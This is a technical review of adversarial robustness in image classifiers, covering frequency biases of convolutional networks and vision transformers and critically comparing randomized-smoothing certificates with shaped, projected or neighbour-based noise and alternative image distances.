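Pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small group of values with one value, often their average. If a layer averages pairs of neighbouring pixels, stripes that alternate between +1 and −1 average to zero and vanish. Slower waves survive, but noise from other frequencies becomes indistinguishable from them once the image has fewer pixels. For a one-dimensional image and averaging over pairs, the group's theorem reduces to a short formula. The best accuracy any classifier can reach after pooling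 is

Φ((ε/σ) / tan(π/P)),

where P is the length of one wave in pixels. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, this gives:

| Wave length in pixels | 32 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 99.96% | 79% | 63% | 58% | 50% |

In real networks, convolutional layers before the pooling could filter out the competing noise and preserve the information. But training then takes longer for the frequencies that pooling weakens, so a milder form of the bias remains.

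To find an architecture's favoured directions without training it, the group gives it random weights θ many times and computes the gradient of its output f with respect to the image. The gradient points in the direction in which the output changes fastest. They then average over the random weights to obtain the matrix

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

The eigenvectors of C, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are the neural anisotropy directions. If vᵀCv is small for a direction v, few random settings of the weights make the output change much along v, so training is less likely to find a solution that uses v.

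Accuracy on the artificial datasets fell steadily when v followed this order, but not when v went from low to high frequency. The order also differs between architectures. For ResNet-18, the leading directions combine several separate frequencies, and for DenseNet-121 they are not ordered neatly from low to high frequency. Frequency is therefore only an approximate guide to what a convolutional network can easily learn.

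Two experiments on CIFAR-10 tested these directions on photographs. In the first, the group trained a ResNet-18 on images that each carried a faint marker, of size 0.05, identifying the class. When the marker lay along the leading directions, the network relied on it and did very badly on unmarked test images. The network barely used a marker along the last directions, and it classified test images nearly as well as usual.

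In the second experiment, they reversed the order of the anisotropy directions in every training and test image. The reversal is another rotation, so it loses no information and preserves every pixel distance. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower than on the original images. Reversing the frequencies had lowered it by only a point or two. Networks can adapt to some rotations of the data but not to others, and pixel distance can't be used to distinguish them.

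### Linear convolutional networks

Mathematicians can say exactly which distance fits linear convolutional networks. These networks have several convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer, with no non-linear step between them. However many layers it has, such a network computes a single score βᵀx for an input x, and the sign of the score determines the class. But gradient descent arrives at a different β than it would for a linear network without convolutions.

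The result uses the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of D numbers into waves:

β̂[d] = (1/√D) Σₚ β[p] e^(−2πipd/D).

The size of the complex number β̂[d] is the strength of the wave that completes d cycles over the list, and its angle gives the wave's position. Like the cosine transform, this transform preserves Euclidean length.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, showed that with L layers, training moves towards a β that satisfies the conditions for minimising

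Σ |β̂[d]|^(2/L)

while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With two layers, this is the sum of the sizes of the Fourier coefficients. Minimising such a sum tends to set most coefficients to zero, and the tendency strengthens with more layers. Without convolutions, the same training minimises the ordinary Euclidean length of β, at any depth.

A short calculation shows where the sum comes from in the two-layer case:

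1. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so |β̂[d]| = |û[d]| × |v̂[d]|, where u and v are the weights of the two layers.
2. Training tends towards the smallest total of squared weights that still separates the examples. In Fourier terms, that total is Σ (|û[d]|² + |v̂[d]|²).
3. For a given product, a sum of two squares is smallest when the two numbers are equal, and it is then twice the product.
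4. The smallest total for a given β is therefore 2 Σ |β̂[d]|.

For an image of four pixels, two possible separators of length 1 are (½, −½, ½, −½) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The first is a pure wave with one nonzero Fourier coefficient, of size 1, so its coefficient sizes sum to 1. The second uses only one pixel and has four coefficients of size ½, which sum to 2. If both classified the training images equally well, a two-layer convolutional network would tend towards the wave, while a network without convolutions would favour neither.

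*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) connects this result to attacks. A change δ shifts the score by at most the largest Fourier coefficient of δ times the sum Σ |β̂[d]|, so the smaller the sum, the larger this coefficient must be before the class can change. Training that minimises the sum therefore produces the linear classifier that is most robust to changes measured by their largest Fourier coefficient, which is called the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. In the four-pixel example, an image with a score of 1 is at pixel distance 1 from the boundary of either separator. In the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, it is at distance 1 from the wave's boundary and only ½ from the other.

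A distance that fits this kind of convolutional network exists, but it treats high and low frequencies alike, so it doesn't reproduce the pattern in photographs. It also doesn't depend on how many frequencies a change affects. In a 32 by 32 greyscale image, a brightness shift that changes one coefficient by 0.1 has a pixel length of 0.1, while changing all 1,024 coefficients by 0.1 has a pixel length of 3.2. Both changes have a Fourier length of 0.1. The difference between high and low frequencies in trained networks must come from the images, or from layers such as pooling that the theorem leaves out.

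The theorem may not hold for networks used in practice. It assumes linear layers, filters as wide as the whole image, classes that a plane can separate, and training that continues until the direction of β settles. Gunasekar and colleagues note that narrower filters, which are standard, can change the bias. A deep non-linear network also has no single β, since its gradient differs from image to image. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (2022) covers idealised non-linear convolutional networks with very many units. It finds that they learn rapidly varying functions of a small part of the image more efficiently than networks without convolutions do. This doesn't directly extend the linear result, because "frequency" there means how quickly the output varies with the input, not stripes in a picture. Faghri's thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness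 in Deep Learning* (2021), describes tests of deep CIFAR-10 networks against attacks whose largest Fourier coefficient is limited, but the proof covers only the linear case.

### Newer measurements, including transformers

The experiments on boundary distance by frequency used convolutional networks. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use self-attention to combine information from all of them. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both kinds of classifier and then removed high frequencies from the attacked images, varying how many they removed.

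Convolutional networks classified attacked and normal CIFAR-10 images about equally well when the images contained only low frequencies. Restoring higher frequencies first raised accuracy on the attacked images to about 40%, then reduced it to zero. The attacks against these networks therefore worked mainly through the middle and high frequencies. With only low frequencies, three transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on normal ones, and the gap widened quickly as higher frequencies were restored. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with four kinds of attack.

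One possible reason is that self-attention weakens high frequencies from layer to layer, an argument from earlier work that *Beyond Compression* (2026) reviews. If so, a distance fitted to a convolutional network would give fine detail too much weight for a transformer. Training also matters, since the gap between attacked and normal images also began at lower frequencies in adversarially trained convolutional networks. This agrees with the 2020 finding that such training pushes the boundary away mostly in high-frequency directions.

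The two sets of results are consistent on CIFAR-10, but less so on larger photographs. In 2020, the boundary of ImageNet networks was closest at low frequencies, whereas the 2025 attacks on convolutional networks relied on higher frequencies for Tiny ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. The experiments measured different things. The 2020 experiment searched for the shortest change within one band of frequencies, while the 2025 experiment allowed attacks to use all frequencies at once, mostly with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and then filtered the result. Tiny ImageNet images are also smaller, so even their high frequencies correspond to fairly coarse shapes in a full-size photograph.

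Sensitivity to random noise is uneven in the same way. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that process both pictures and text by adding noise from one frequency band at a time, scaled so that every noisy picture was equally far from the original in pixel distance. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the model was most sensitive to contrast.

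### Averaging and image resolution

The independent pixel noise in randomized smoothing is spread evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, and Cohen and colleagues used this to explain why larger images tolerate more noise. In their illustration, noise with σ = 0.5 obscures a 56 by 56 pixel image much more than a 224 by 224 pixel version of it.

In a smooth part of a photograph, a 2 by 2 block of pixels might have the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.53. Replacing all four with their average, 0.515, changes none of them by more than 0.015. If each pixel also has independent noise with σ = 0.5, the average of the four noise values has a standard deviation of 0.5/√4, or 0.25, so averaging halves the noise but barely changes the picture. Shrinking the larger image to 56 by 56 pixels averages 4 by 4 blocks, which reduces the noise to 0.5/√16, or 0.125.

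The same calculation works for pixel distances over a whole image. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7. Averaging 2 by 2 blocks removes three quarters of its squared length, or a part with a length of about 24. If adjacent pixels in the photograph differ by 0.08 on average and diagonal ones by 0.11, averaging changes the photograph by only about 3.1. A network can therefore average out most of the noise while changing the photograph little, provided it has learned to work without the fine detail. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 27.5% on blurred images had not learned to do this.

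Averaging does not remove every change, however. If an attacker brightens every pixel by the same amount, for example, the change survives any averaging.

The standard certificate cannot reflect these differences between directions. When the noise is equal in every direction, the votes at x can certify only a ball, which has the same radius along fine stripes as along broad shading. Certifying a larger radius in the less sensitive directions requires either more information about the network or larger noise in those directions.

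## Noise shaped to the data around an image

Anisotropic noise, which is larger in some directions than in others, gives a certificate that reaches farther in the directions with more noise. This amounts to replacing pixel distance with a weighted distance. Since 2021, several groups have fitted the shape of the noise to each image, to the training set or to an image's nearest neighbours. The certified regions grew enormously in volume, but among methods whose certificates cover the classifier people would actually run, protection against the smallest harmful change improved little.

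### From a ball to an ellipsoid

A covariance matrix Σ describes the shape of Gaussian noise. The noise is always independent along some set of perpendicular directions, each with a noise scale. If each direction corresponds to a single pixel value, Σ is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the squared noise scales. Multiplying an alteration δ by Σ^(−1/2) divides its component in each direction by the noise scale in that direction.

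The certificate follows from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues by a change of variables:

1. Describe an altered image x + δ by the new coordinates z = Σ^(−1/2)δ.
2. In these coordinates the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction.
3. The theorem therefore applies with σ = 1, and the answer stays the same while ‖z‖ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A).
4. In the original coordinates, this condition is ‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖ < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

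The certified region is an ellipsoid whose half-axis in each direction is Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the noise scale in that direction. If the noise scales are equal, the region is the usual ball.

In this example, an image lies at the origin of a plane, and the decision boundary is a vertical line one unit to its right. The table compares three kinds of noise, and the last one reaches the limit for 100,000 noisy copies.

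| Horizontal σ | Vertical σ | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Half-axes | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 and 10 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.38 and 38 | 45 |

Stretching the noise vertically does not weaken the certificate here, because vertical moves never cross the boundary. The second region contains the first, so it is better against any attack. The third has the largest area but does not cover horizontal changes between 0.38 and 1. An attacker would push the image horizontally, so the third certificate is the weakest of the three against the attack that matters most.

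In thousands of dimensions, volume is even less informative. Making a ball 1% wider in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion, while shrinking it to a thousandth of its width in one direction divides the volume by only 1,000. A method that did both could produce a region with far more volume but almost no protection in that direction.

### A noise scale for every pixel value

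Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, proposed two ways to compare certified regions of different shapes. The first treats a region as superior to any region it contains. The second compares size by the "proxy radius", which is Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the geometric mean of the noise scales. The proxy radius is proportional to the Nth root of the region's volume and equals the ordinary radius when the region is a ball. In the example above, the proxy radii are 1, 3.2 and 3.8.

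ANCER searches for a separate noise scale for each pixel value of each test image. It maximises the proxy radius while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the best ball from the single-σ search of Alfarra and colleagues. In practice, the program solves a relaxed version of this problem. It starts from the single-σ result and takes 100 steps, using 100 noisy copies of the image at each step.

The condition guards against the thin ellipsoids that maximizing volume can produce, and the ball inside the ellipsoid grew. With networks trained as Cohen and colleagues proposed, fixed noise certified 51% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, the single-σ search 62% and ANCER 77%. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the figures were 41%, 46% and 62%. The radii are ordinary pixel distances, equal to the shortest half-axis, and each percentage is the best across several training noise scales. Part of ANCER's gain may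 come from a longer search, since it continues from where the single-σ search stopped.

The shape of the noise differs from image to image, so each certificate is valid only if the noise chosen for the original image stays fixed. To fix this, Eiras and colleagues add the memory that Alfarra and colleagues used and have the classifier abstain whenever two certified regions overlap, which rarely happened.

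Without a memory, a map of noise scales would have to change very slowly between images. The approximation for a changing σ still applies if h is the root-mean-square relative change across all pixel values. For CIFAR-10 and p_A = 0.99, no certificate is possible once h exceeds about 3.0%. Increases and decreases do not cancel, so a worst-case classifier can detect a 3% rise in the noise in half the pixels and a 3% fall in the other half as easily as a 3% rise everywhere, even though the mixed change barely affects the typical length of the noise.

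### Ellipsoids at any angle

A diagonal Σ can stretch the certificate only along individual pixel values. Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, point out that ANCER therefore depends on how the data are oriented. It can work well when the data vary mainly along one axis, but not after all the points are rotated.

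This matters for photographs because convolutional networks are more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than others, and a wave pattern involves all the pixels at once. Noise that is independent between pixels has the same expected strength at every frequency of the Fourier transform, even if it is stronger in some parts of the picture than others. ANCER can protect the sky more than the face in a portrait, but it cannot give fine stripes across the whole picture a longer half-axis than broad shading.

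Labarbarie and colleagues search over all covariance matrices instead. An ordinary gradient step could produce an invalid covariance matrix, with a negative variance in some direction, so they treat the valid matrices as a curved space and take each step along it, a technique called Riemannian optimisation. On MNIST, their method had higher certified accuracy than ANCER at almost every proxy radius, and its advantage grew with the radius and with the training noise.

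The comparison uses only the proxy radius, and the search gives the shortest half-axis a weight of just one millionth, compared with 2 in ANCER. The search keeps every noise scale at or above the best single σ, but wider noise can still shorten the half-axes by lowering p_A. The result is good evidence of larger volume but gives little information about worst-case attacks.

The method is also computationally demanding, because a full covariance matrix has 307,720 free parameters for an MNIST image, 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 and about 11 billion for ImageNet. Labarbarie and colleagues consider CIFAR-10 feasible but ImageNet very challenging. They also acknowledge that choosing a matrix for each image means "one network is defined and optimised for each input data". In their setting, an attacker faces the network chosen for the original image, so the guarantee is again the frozen one.

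### Discarding directions altogether

Both difficulties disappear if the noise has the same shape for every image and the classifier ignores directions without noise. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) find the principal components of the training images, the perpendicular directions in which the images vary most. For CIFAR-10 they keep 450 of the 3,072 directions. The program projects each image onto those 450, adds noise there, rebuilds a picture and classifies it.

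If U is the matrix of the kept directions and R the certified radius among them, the answer stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is an infinitely long cylinder. When R = 0.5, it covers a change of length 5 if the part of the change within the kept directions has length at most 0.5, because the projection removes the rest before the image reaches the classifier. Since U and σ are the same for every image, the certificate applies to the deployed classifier without memory or frozen noise.

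Ordinary networks are vulnerable to changes along the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected CIFAR-10 network using only directions that together account for 1% of the variation in the images. These attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones when allowed to change each pixel value by four times as much, and people could still easily recognise the altered images. The projected classifier is provably immune to such attacks. Its accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing.

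They report that their certified regions are 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's. The table converts each median volume to the radius of a ball with that volume.

| Method | Median certified volume | Radius of a ball of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 10^−4377 | 0.51 |
| ANCER, without memory | 10^−3881 | 0.73 |
| Projection to 450 directions | 10^−3175 | 1.24 |

This conversion turns 706 orders of magnitude into a factor of 1.7. Even within a distance of 1.24, not every alteration is safe. Projection removes a large class of attacks completely, but an attacker can still work entirely within the kept directions, where the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

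Pfrommer and colleagues include ANCER in this comparison without its memory, because the memory makes it unclear which classifier the certificate describes. They treat ANCER's figures as optimistic upper bounds.

### Noise maps from a network

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) returns to a separate noise scale for each pixel value. Its system, UCAN, also shifts the noise by an offset μ, which may differ between pixels. Here Σ is the matrix that multiplies the noise, so the covariance is Σ² and the certificate, ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R, has no square root. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 before this scaling, R is Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the ellipsoid is the same as ANCER's, although the paper describes its proof as tighter than ANCER's.

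UCAN has three versions:

- A fixed pattern puts little noise at the centre of every picture and more towards the edges.
- A learned map is the same for every image in a dataset.
- A small network produces a new map and a new offset for each image.

The fixed pattern and the learned map are global, so their certificates hold for the deployed classifier. Both increased the proxy radius considerably, but at a given pixel radius the learned map improved certified accuracy only modestly, and the fixed pattern slightly reduced it on CIFAR-10.

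The large gains come from the version that adapts to each image. On CIFAR-10 it classified 85% of images correctly and certified 77% at radius 1.0 and 65% at radius 2.25. The paper lists 83%, 22% and 4% for the original method. It argues that these certificates are sound because σ(x) and μ(x) depend only on the clean image and stay the same for every alteration of it. This proves the frozen guarantee, but UCAN's prediction procedure generates the noise from whatever image it receives, including an altered one.

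This gap is especially serious for the offset, because the offset doesn't appear in the certificate. Suppose the generating network classifies the clean image correctly and adds a bright mark whose position indicates the class. The base classifier then only has to detect the mark, so nearly all noisy copies get the same label even under heavy noise. If the offset is held fixed, no moderate alteration removes the mark, and the certificate is large and correct. But in deployment, an attacker can alter the image so that the generating network misclassifies it and puts the mark in the wrong place. Certified accuracy would then be just the ordinary accuracy of the generating network, which is unprotected.

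The trained generator may not do anything that crude, but its training rewards offsets that help the classifier, and the paper reports that it produces large offsets to compensate for high noise. Certified accuracy falls by only 20 points between radius 0 and radius 2.25, as one would expect if the offsets contained some information about the image's class.

### Noise along the differences between neighbours

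Unlike these methods, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses an image's neighbours to choose the directions in which to add noise. The neighbour-distance rule used them to choose how much noise to add. The idea is that real images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Differences between similar images show which way this surface runs, and noise in those directions should resemble natural variation.

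Their program certifies an image x as follows:

1. Find the 500 training images nearest to x in pixel distance.
2. Compute the principal components u₁, u₂, … of these neighbours and the variance λ_j along each one.
3. Add noise to x with standard deviation σ√λ_j along u_j, and no noise in any other direction.
4. Classify 30 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100 to compute the lower bound on p_A.
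5. Compute r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Whitening divides lengths along each component by √λ_j, which makes the noise equal in all components. The certified region is a ball of radius r in whitened coordinates, which corresponds to an ellipsoid with half-axes r√λ_j in image space.

Here the noise scale along each component is σ times the neighbours' standard deviation. Suppose that standard deviation is 20 along a component that changes the lighting and 1 along a component that changes the shape of an eyebrow. With σ = 0.5, the noise scales are 10 and 0.5. If all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.933, so r is 0.75 and the half-axes along these two components are 15 and 0.75.

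In the main image test, a network classifies celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset by whether the person is smiling. Certified accuracy here is the share of images classified correctly with any positive radius, which corresponds to the R = 0 column in the earlier tables. On 100 test images with σ = 0.5, it was 92% with the shaped noise and 45% with ordinary noise. The network without smoothing was also 92% accurate.

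Under ordinary noise at this level, the classifier scored 45% only because it answered "no smile" for every image, and 45 of the 100 people were not smiling. It also received the largest radius that 100 copies allow, because its answer never changed.

### Equal σ, unequal noise

The two methods add very different amounts of noise at the same σ. A CelebA image has 150,528 values, so ordinary noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, while the shaped noise has a typical length of 30. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare four kinds of noise in an appendix. One is ordinary noise shrunk to the length of the shaped noise, and another is noise of that length spread evenly over the neighbours' components. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

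| σ | Length of shaped noise | Ordinary noise | Ordinary, matched length | Even noise within the components | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2.0 | 121 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

At σ = 0.5, matching the length closes 35 points of the 46-point gap between ordinary and shaped noise. Restricting the noise to the neighbours' components closes another nine, and scaling it by their variances closes the last two. At σ = 1.0, the restriction accounts for most of the gap. The scaling, which gives the ellipsoid its shape, adds at most five images in 100 at any σ tested. The sample is small, but the gap persisted in runs with up to 1,000 test images and in runs with up to 1,000 noisy copies.

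Ordinary noise was also at a disadvantage because Niazi and colleagues neither retrained the network on noisy images nor added a denoiser. With a denoiser and σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin's classifier correctly labeled most ImageNet photographs, choosing among a thousand classes. A smile detector chooses between only two, so one prepared for noise would very probably score above 45%. Shaped noise has the practical advantage of needing less preparation, because its pictures still look like faces, but the experiment doesn't compare the two methods at their best.

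### How much the ellipsoid covers

Five hundred neighbours define at most 499 directions, about a third of one per cent of the 150,528 in pixel space. The ellipsoid has no thickness in any other direction, so it does not cover a change with even a tiny component outside those 499. This excludes practically every adversarial example and every real photograph other than x itself. Projected smoothing, by contrast, covers all changes outside its subspace because it erases them, whereas the smile detector still receives them.

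Even within the 499 directions, the certified radius is small compared with the differences between real faces. Whitening gives the neighbours a variance of 1 in every direction, so they typically lie √499, or about 22, from their average. The certified radius at σ = 0.5 is at most 0.75, about a thirtieth of that distance. With 100,000 noisy copies it could reach 1.9, which is still less than a tenth.

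In pixel distance, the published volumes imply that the ellipsoid has a typical half-axis of about 0.9 at σ = 0.5. Ordinary noise of matched length has a σ of 0.078 and can certify a radius of at most 0.12, though in all 150,528 directions. The small ball is the better choice for a user who fears an attacker, while the ellipsoid is more useful to someone interested only in variation along the neighbours' components.

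Niazi and colleagues prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as the number of neighbours grows, provided the neighbours stay close to x. The sampling error in their bound is small only if the surface has far fewer dimensions than there are neighbours. The main experiments keep every direction the neighbours define, so some may be due to chance. Keeping fewer directions made little difference at small and moderate σ and sometimes helped at large σ.

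Another concern is that natural variation may include the feature the classifier should detect. Niazi and colleagues list altered smiles and open or closed mouths among the changes that the shaped noise produced. A smile detector that keeps giving the same answer along such a direction becomes wrong once the smile disappears. A longer certificate would therefore not automatically be better, although the certified ellipsoids are probably too short for this to matter often.

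### When the neighbours change

The guarantee holds with the covariance fixed at its value for x. Niazi and colleagues compare this to standard smoothing, but the deployed classifier in standard smoothing uses the same noise for every image, while this one would look up the neighbours again for each new image.

The covariance depends on x only through the choice of neighbours. An altered image with the same 500 neighbours gets the same noise, so the argument for locally constant noise applies. The certificate for the deployed classifier therefore extends to the edge of the ellipsoid or to the nearest point where the set of neighbours changes, whichever is closer.

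That point is likely to be very close. If an image a is in the set and an image b is not, they change places when x has moved by

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)

straight towards b's side. Suppose the 500th neighbour is at distance 60.00, the next image at 60.01, and the two are 85 apart. The exchange happens after a move of 0.007. With one neighbour replaced, the noise fills a slightly tilted set of directions, and almost no noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other. A worst-case classifier can then tell the two kinds of noise apart from a single copy, so p_A at x guarantees nothing about the vote at the altered image. A smooth weighting of the neighbours would avoid the sudden exchange, but the noise would then change continuously and face the dimension limit.

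The doubt about pixel distance also applies to this method, which uses that distance to find the neighbours. CelebA is favourable because its portraits are cropped and aligned so that eyes and mouths fall in about the same place. Niazi and colleagues say that their assumption is less natural for raw photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere, and that handling such shifts needs further research.

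For ImageNet, the noise is applied to a list of concept strengths that another network extracts from the picture. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.8% with shaped noise and zero with ordinary noise. These certificates cover changes to the list, so using them against an attacker who changes pixels would require a bound on how far a given pixel change can move the list.

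## Other distances between images, and what they could do for the noise level

Súkeník and colleagues proposed looking for a distance that better reflects images and convolutional networks. Such a distance could be used to set the noise scale σ(x) while the certificate still covers a ball in pixel distance. It could also replace pixel distance in the certificate itself, which would then cover a different set of attacks.

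A better distance that is used only to choose σ can put the extra noise on more suitable images, but it cannot make σ vary more widely. σ could vary much more if the certificate itself measured changes with a distance that depends on only a few numbers describing each image. The guarantee would then cover only changes to those numbers, unless the classifier ignores everything else.

### A new distance for choosing σ

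In the neighbour-distance rule, the logarithm of σ(x) rises by r for each unit of the neighbour distance d(x). Suppose we compute d(x) with a new distance D. The certificate for slowly changing noise then needs a number L such that

|D(x + δ, z) − D(x, z)| ≤ L‖δ‖

for every image x, every change δ and every training image z. If this holds, the average d(x) also changes by at most L‖δ‖. The logarithm of σ(x) changes by at most rL‖δ‖, so the rule has semi-elasticity rL. With pixel distance, L is 1. A distance with L = 5 would need r = 0.002 to keep the semi-elasticity at 0.01.

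Dividing r by L has the same effect as dividing D by L, and D/L is never larger than pixel distance. (With x = z, the inequality gives D(z + δ, z) ≤ L‖δ‖, because D(z, z) = 0.) The noise scales of two images can therefore still differ by a factor of at most e^(0.01 × pixel distance), which kept σ within a factor of 1.74 over the whole CIFAR-10 cube. A new distance can rank the images better within this range but cannot widen it.

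A distance could avoid this by staying almost flat around each image and changing quickly in the gaps between images, because the inequality only has to hold inside the certified balls. But someone would then have to prove that the distance is that flat around each image, and the result would be much like locally constant noise. The learned estimator of Sun and colleagues already finds regions of locally constant noise without comparing images.

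None of the main proposals for varying σ uses a perceptual distance or a distance between network features. They search for σ at each image, measure pixel distances to neighbours, or train a network to output σ. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also trains a selector network, which takes the image and returns a noise scale. A training penalty keeps the noise close to a target level. In one version, the selector has a second input that lets the user change the noise level at test time without retraining.

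### Fewer coordinates in the certificate

If the program describes each image by a short list of numbers, adds noise to the list and certifies a ball around it, the dimension limit depends on the length of the list. For p_A = 0.99, the simple bound from Súkeník and colleagues rules out a certificate when σ₁/σ₀ is below about 0.96 in 3,072 dimensions, but in 50 dimensions only when it is below about 0.63. The table also gives the exact limits from the chi-squared distribution, which are somewhat stricter.

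| Coordinates | Simple bound | Lowest possible σ₁/σ₀ | Highest possible σ₁/σ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.12 | 2.58 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| 450 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

In 50 coordinates, σ can fall by 22% before the certificate disappears, compared with 3% for all 3072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The approximation for the certified radius depends on N and r only through Nr², so r can be √(3072/50) ≈ 7.8 times as large in 50 coordinates for the same loss.

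However, the certificate covers only changes within those 50 coordinates. If the classifier also uses the rest of the image, an attacker can change that part instead. The projected smoothing of Pfrommer and colleagues avoids this by erasing all but 450 directions before classification.

They kept σ constant, but their method could be combined with the neighbour-distance rule, provided the rule also compares only the projected images. In 450 coordinates, r could be 2.6 times as large, so the average CIFAR-10 image would get up to 14% more noise than the base level, instead of about 5%. The true figure would be lower, because projection brings the neighbours closer. The range would still be small, but widening it this way would not reduce the certified radius any further.

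### Tangent distance

Patrice Simard and colleagues designed the tangent distance in the 1990s for handwritten digits. If we shift, rotate or thicken a digit z by small amounts, the resulting images form a curved surface in pixel space. The tangent distance replaces this surface with the flat plane that touches it at z, and measures how far x is from the plane:

D(x, z) = the smallest value of ‖x − z − T_z a‖ over all a.

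Each column of T_z is the direction in which the image starts to move under one transformation, and the corresponding entry of a gives the amount of that transformation. The usual version also lets x move along its own tangent plane.

A pattern of smooth stripes, 16 pixels from one bright stripe to the next and scaled to length 1, moves a pixel distance of 0.39 when shifted by one pixel. The tangent distance is only 0.08, because most of the change lies along the tangent plane. After a four-pixel shift, the pixel distance is 1.41 and the tangent distance is 1.00, because the plane no longer follows the curved surface of shifted images.

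The one-sided version in the formula has L = 1 because it is the distance from x to a fixed plane, and moving x changes that distance by at most the length of the move. It could therefore replace pixel distance in the neighbour-distance rule without changing r or the certificate. The two-sided version is harder to use because the plane at x turns as x changes, so there is no simple bound.

The one-sided distance also contains no trained network that an attacker could exploit. However, it corrects only for small transformations, so photographs of two different cats remain far apart because they are not shifted copies of each other. It is more promising for MNIST digits. In *Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification*, Snow and Van lent (2016) treated the tangent distance as the state of the art for comparing such digits and used it as the benchmark for their own method.

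### Earth mover's distance

Snow and Van lent's method uses the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which treats the brightness of an image as a pile of earth. This distance is the least total work needed to rearrange one image's brightness into the other's, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves.

Snow and Van lent illustrate the earth mover's distance with a five-by-five grid of pixels, two of which are black. Moving both black pixels to positions that were white gives a Euclidean distance of 2, the largest possible. The earth mover's distance is about 0.9, since each black pixel travels 0.45 of the picture's width, and it would be larger if the pixels had moved farther.

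The earlier 8 by 8 pixel image with a light vertical line also shows the difference. Moving the line by one pixel or by three gave the same pixel distance, 2.4, while random speckles of 0.2 gave only 1.6. If brightness travels along rows and columns, the earth mover's distance is 4.8 for a move of one pixel, 14.4 for three, and at least 6.4 for speckles that leave the total brightness unchanged. A nearest-neighbour search using this distance would rank the line moved by one pixel as closest to the original, as a person would.

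This improvement in ranking comes with a large L, which limits how much the distance can change σ. The worst change for its length is a gradual shift of brightness from one corner towards the opposite one, which gives L = 25.9 for the small grid. Dividing by L reduces the distances for the two moved lines to 0.19 and 0.56, so at the same semi-elasticity they would change σ much less than a pixel distance of 2.4 does.

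### Smoothing the flow of brightness

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, used the earth mover's distance in the certificate instead. They scale each image so that its values sum to 1, and describe a change by how much brightness flows between each pair of adjacent pixels. The smallest total flow that turns one image into another equals the earth mover's distance. Their program adds random amounts to the flows, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. If σ is the width of this noise, the certified radius is

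ρ = (σ/4) log(p_A/(1 − p_A)).

Random flows only exchange brightness between neighbours. If every pixel had independent noise with variance σ², the total brightness of a square patch with a side of k pixels would have variance k²σ². With random flows of the same variance, each pixel gains what its neighbour loses, so only flows across the edge of the patch change its total, and the variance is 4kσ². For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, that is a quarter as much. The noise is weak in broad shading and strong in fine detail, which suits photographs because their content is mostly in the broad shapes.

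On MNIST with σ = 0.01, the smoothed classifier was 98.0% accurate and had a median certified radius of 0.0132. Adding Laplace noise to the pixels and converting the certificate gave a median of at most 0.0062. On CIFAR-10 the best median was 0.00022, with an accuracy of 77.6%.

These radii are tiny. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel moves all of its brightness by one pixel, which is an earth mover's distance of 1. The MNIST certificate allows only 1.3% of the brightness to move that far, so it doesn't cover a one-pixel shift, even though the distance is meant to treat shifts as small changes.

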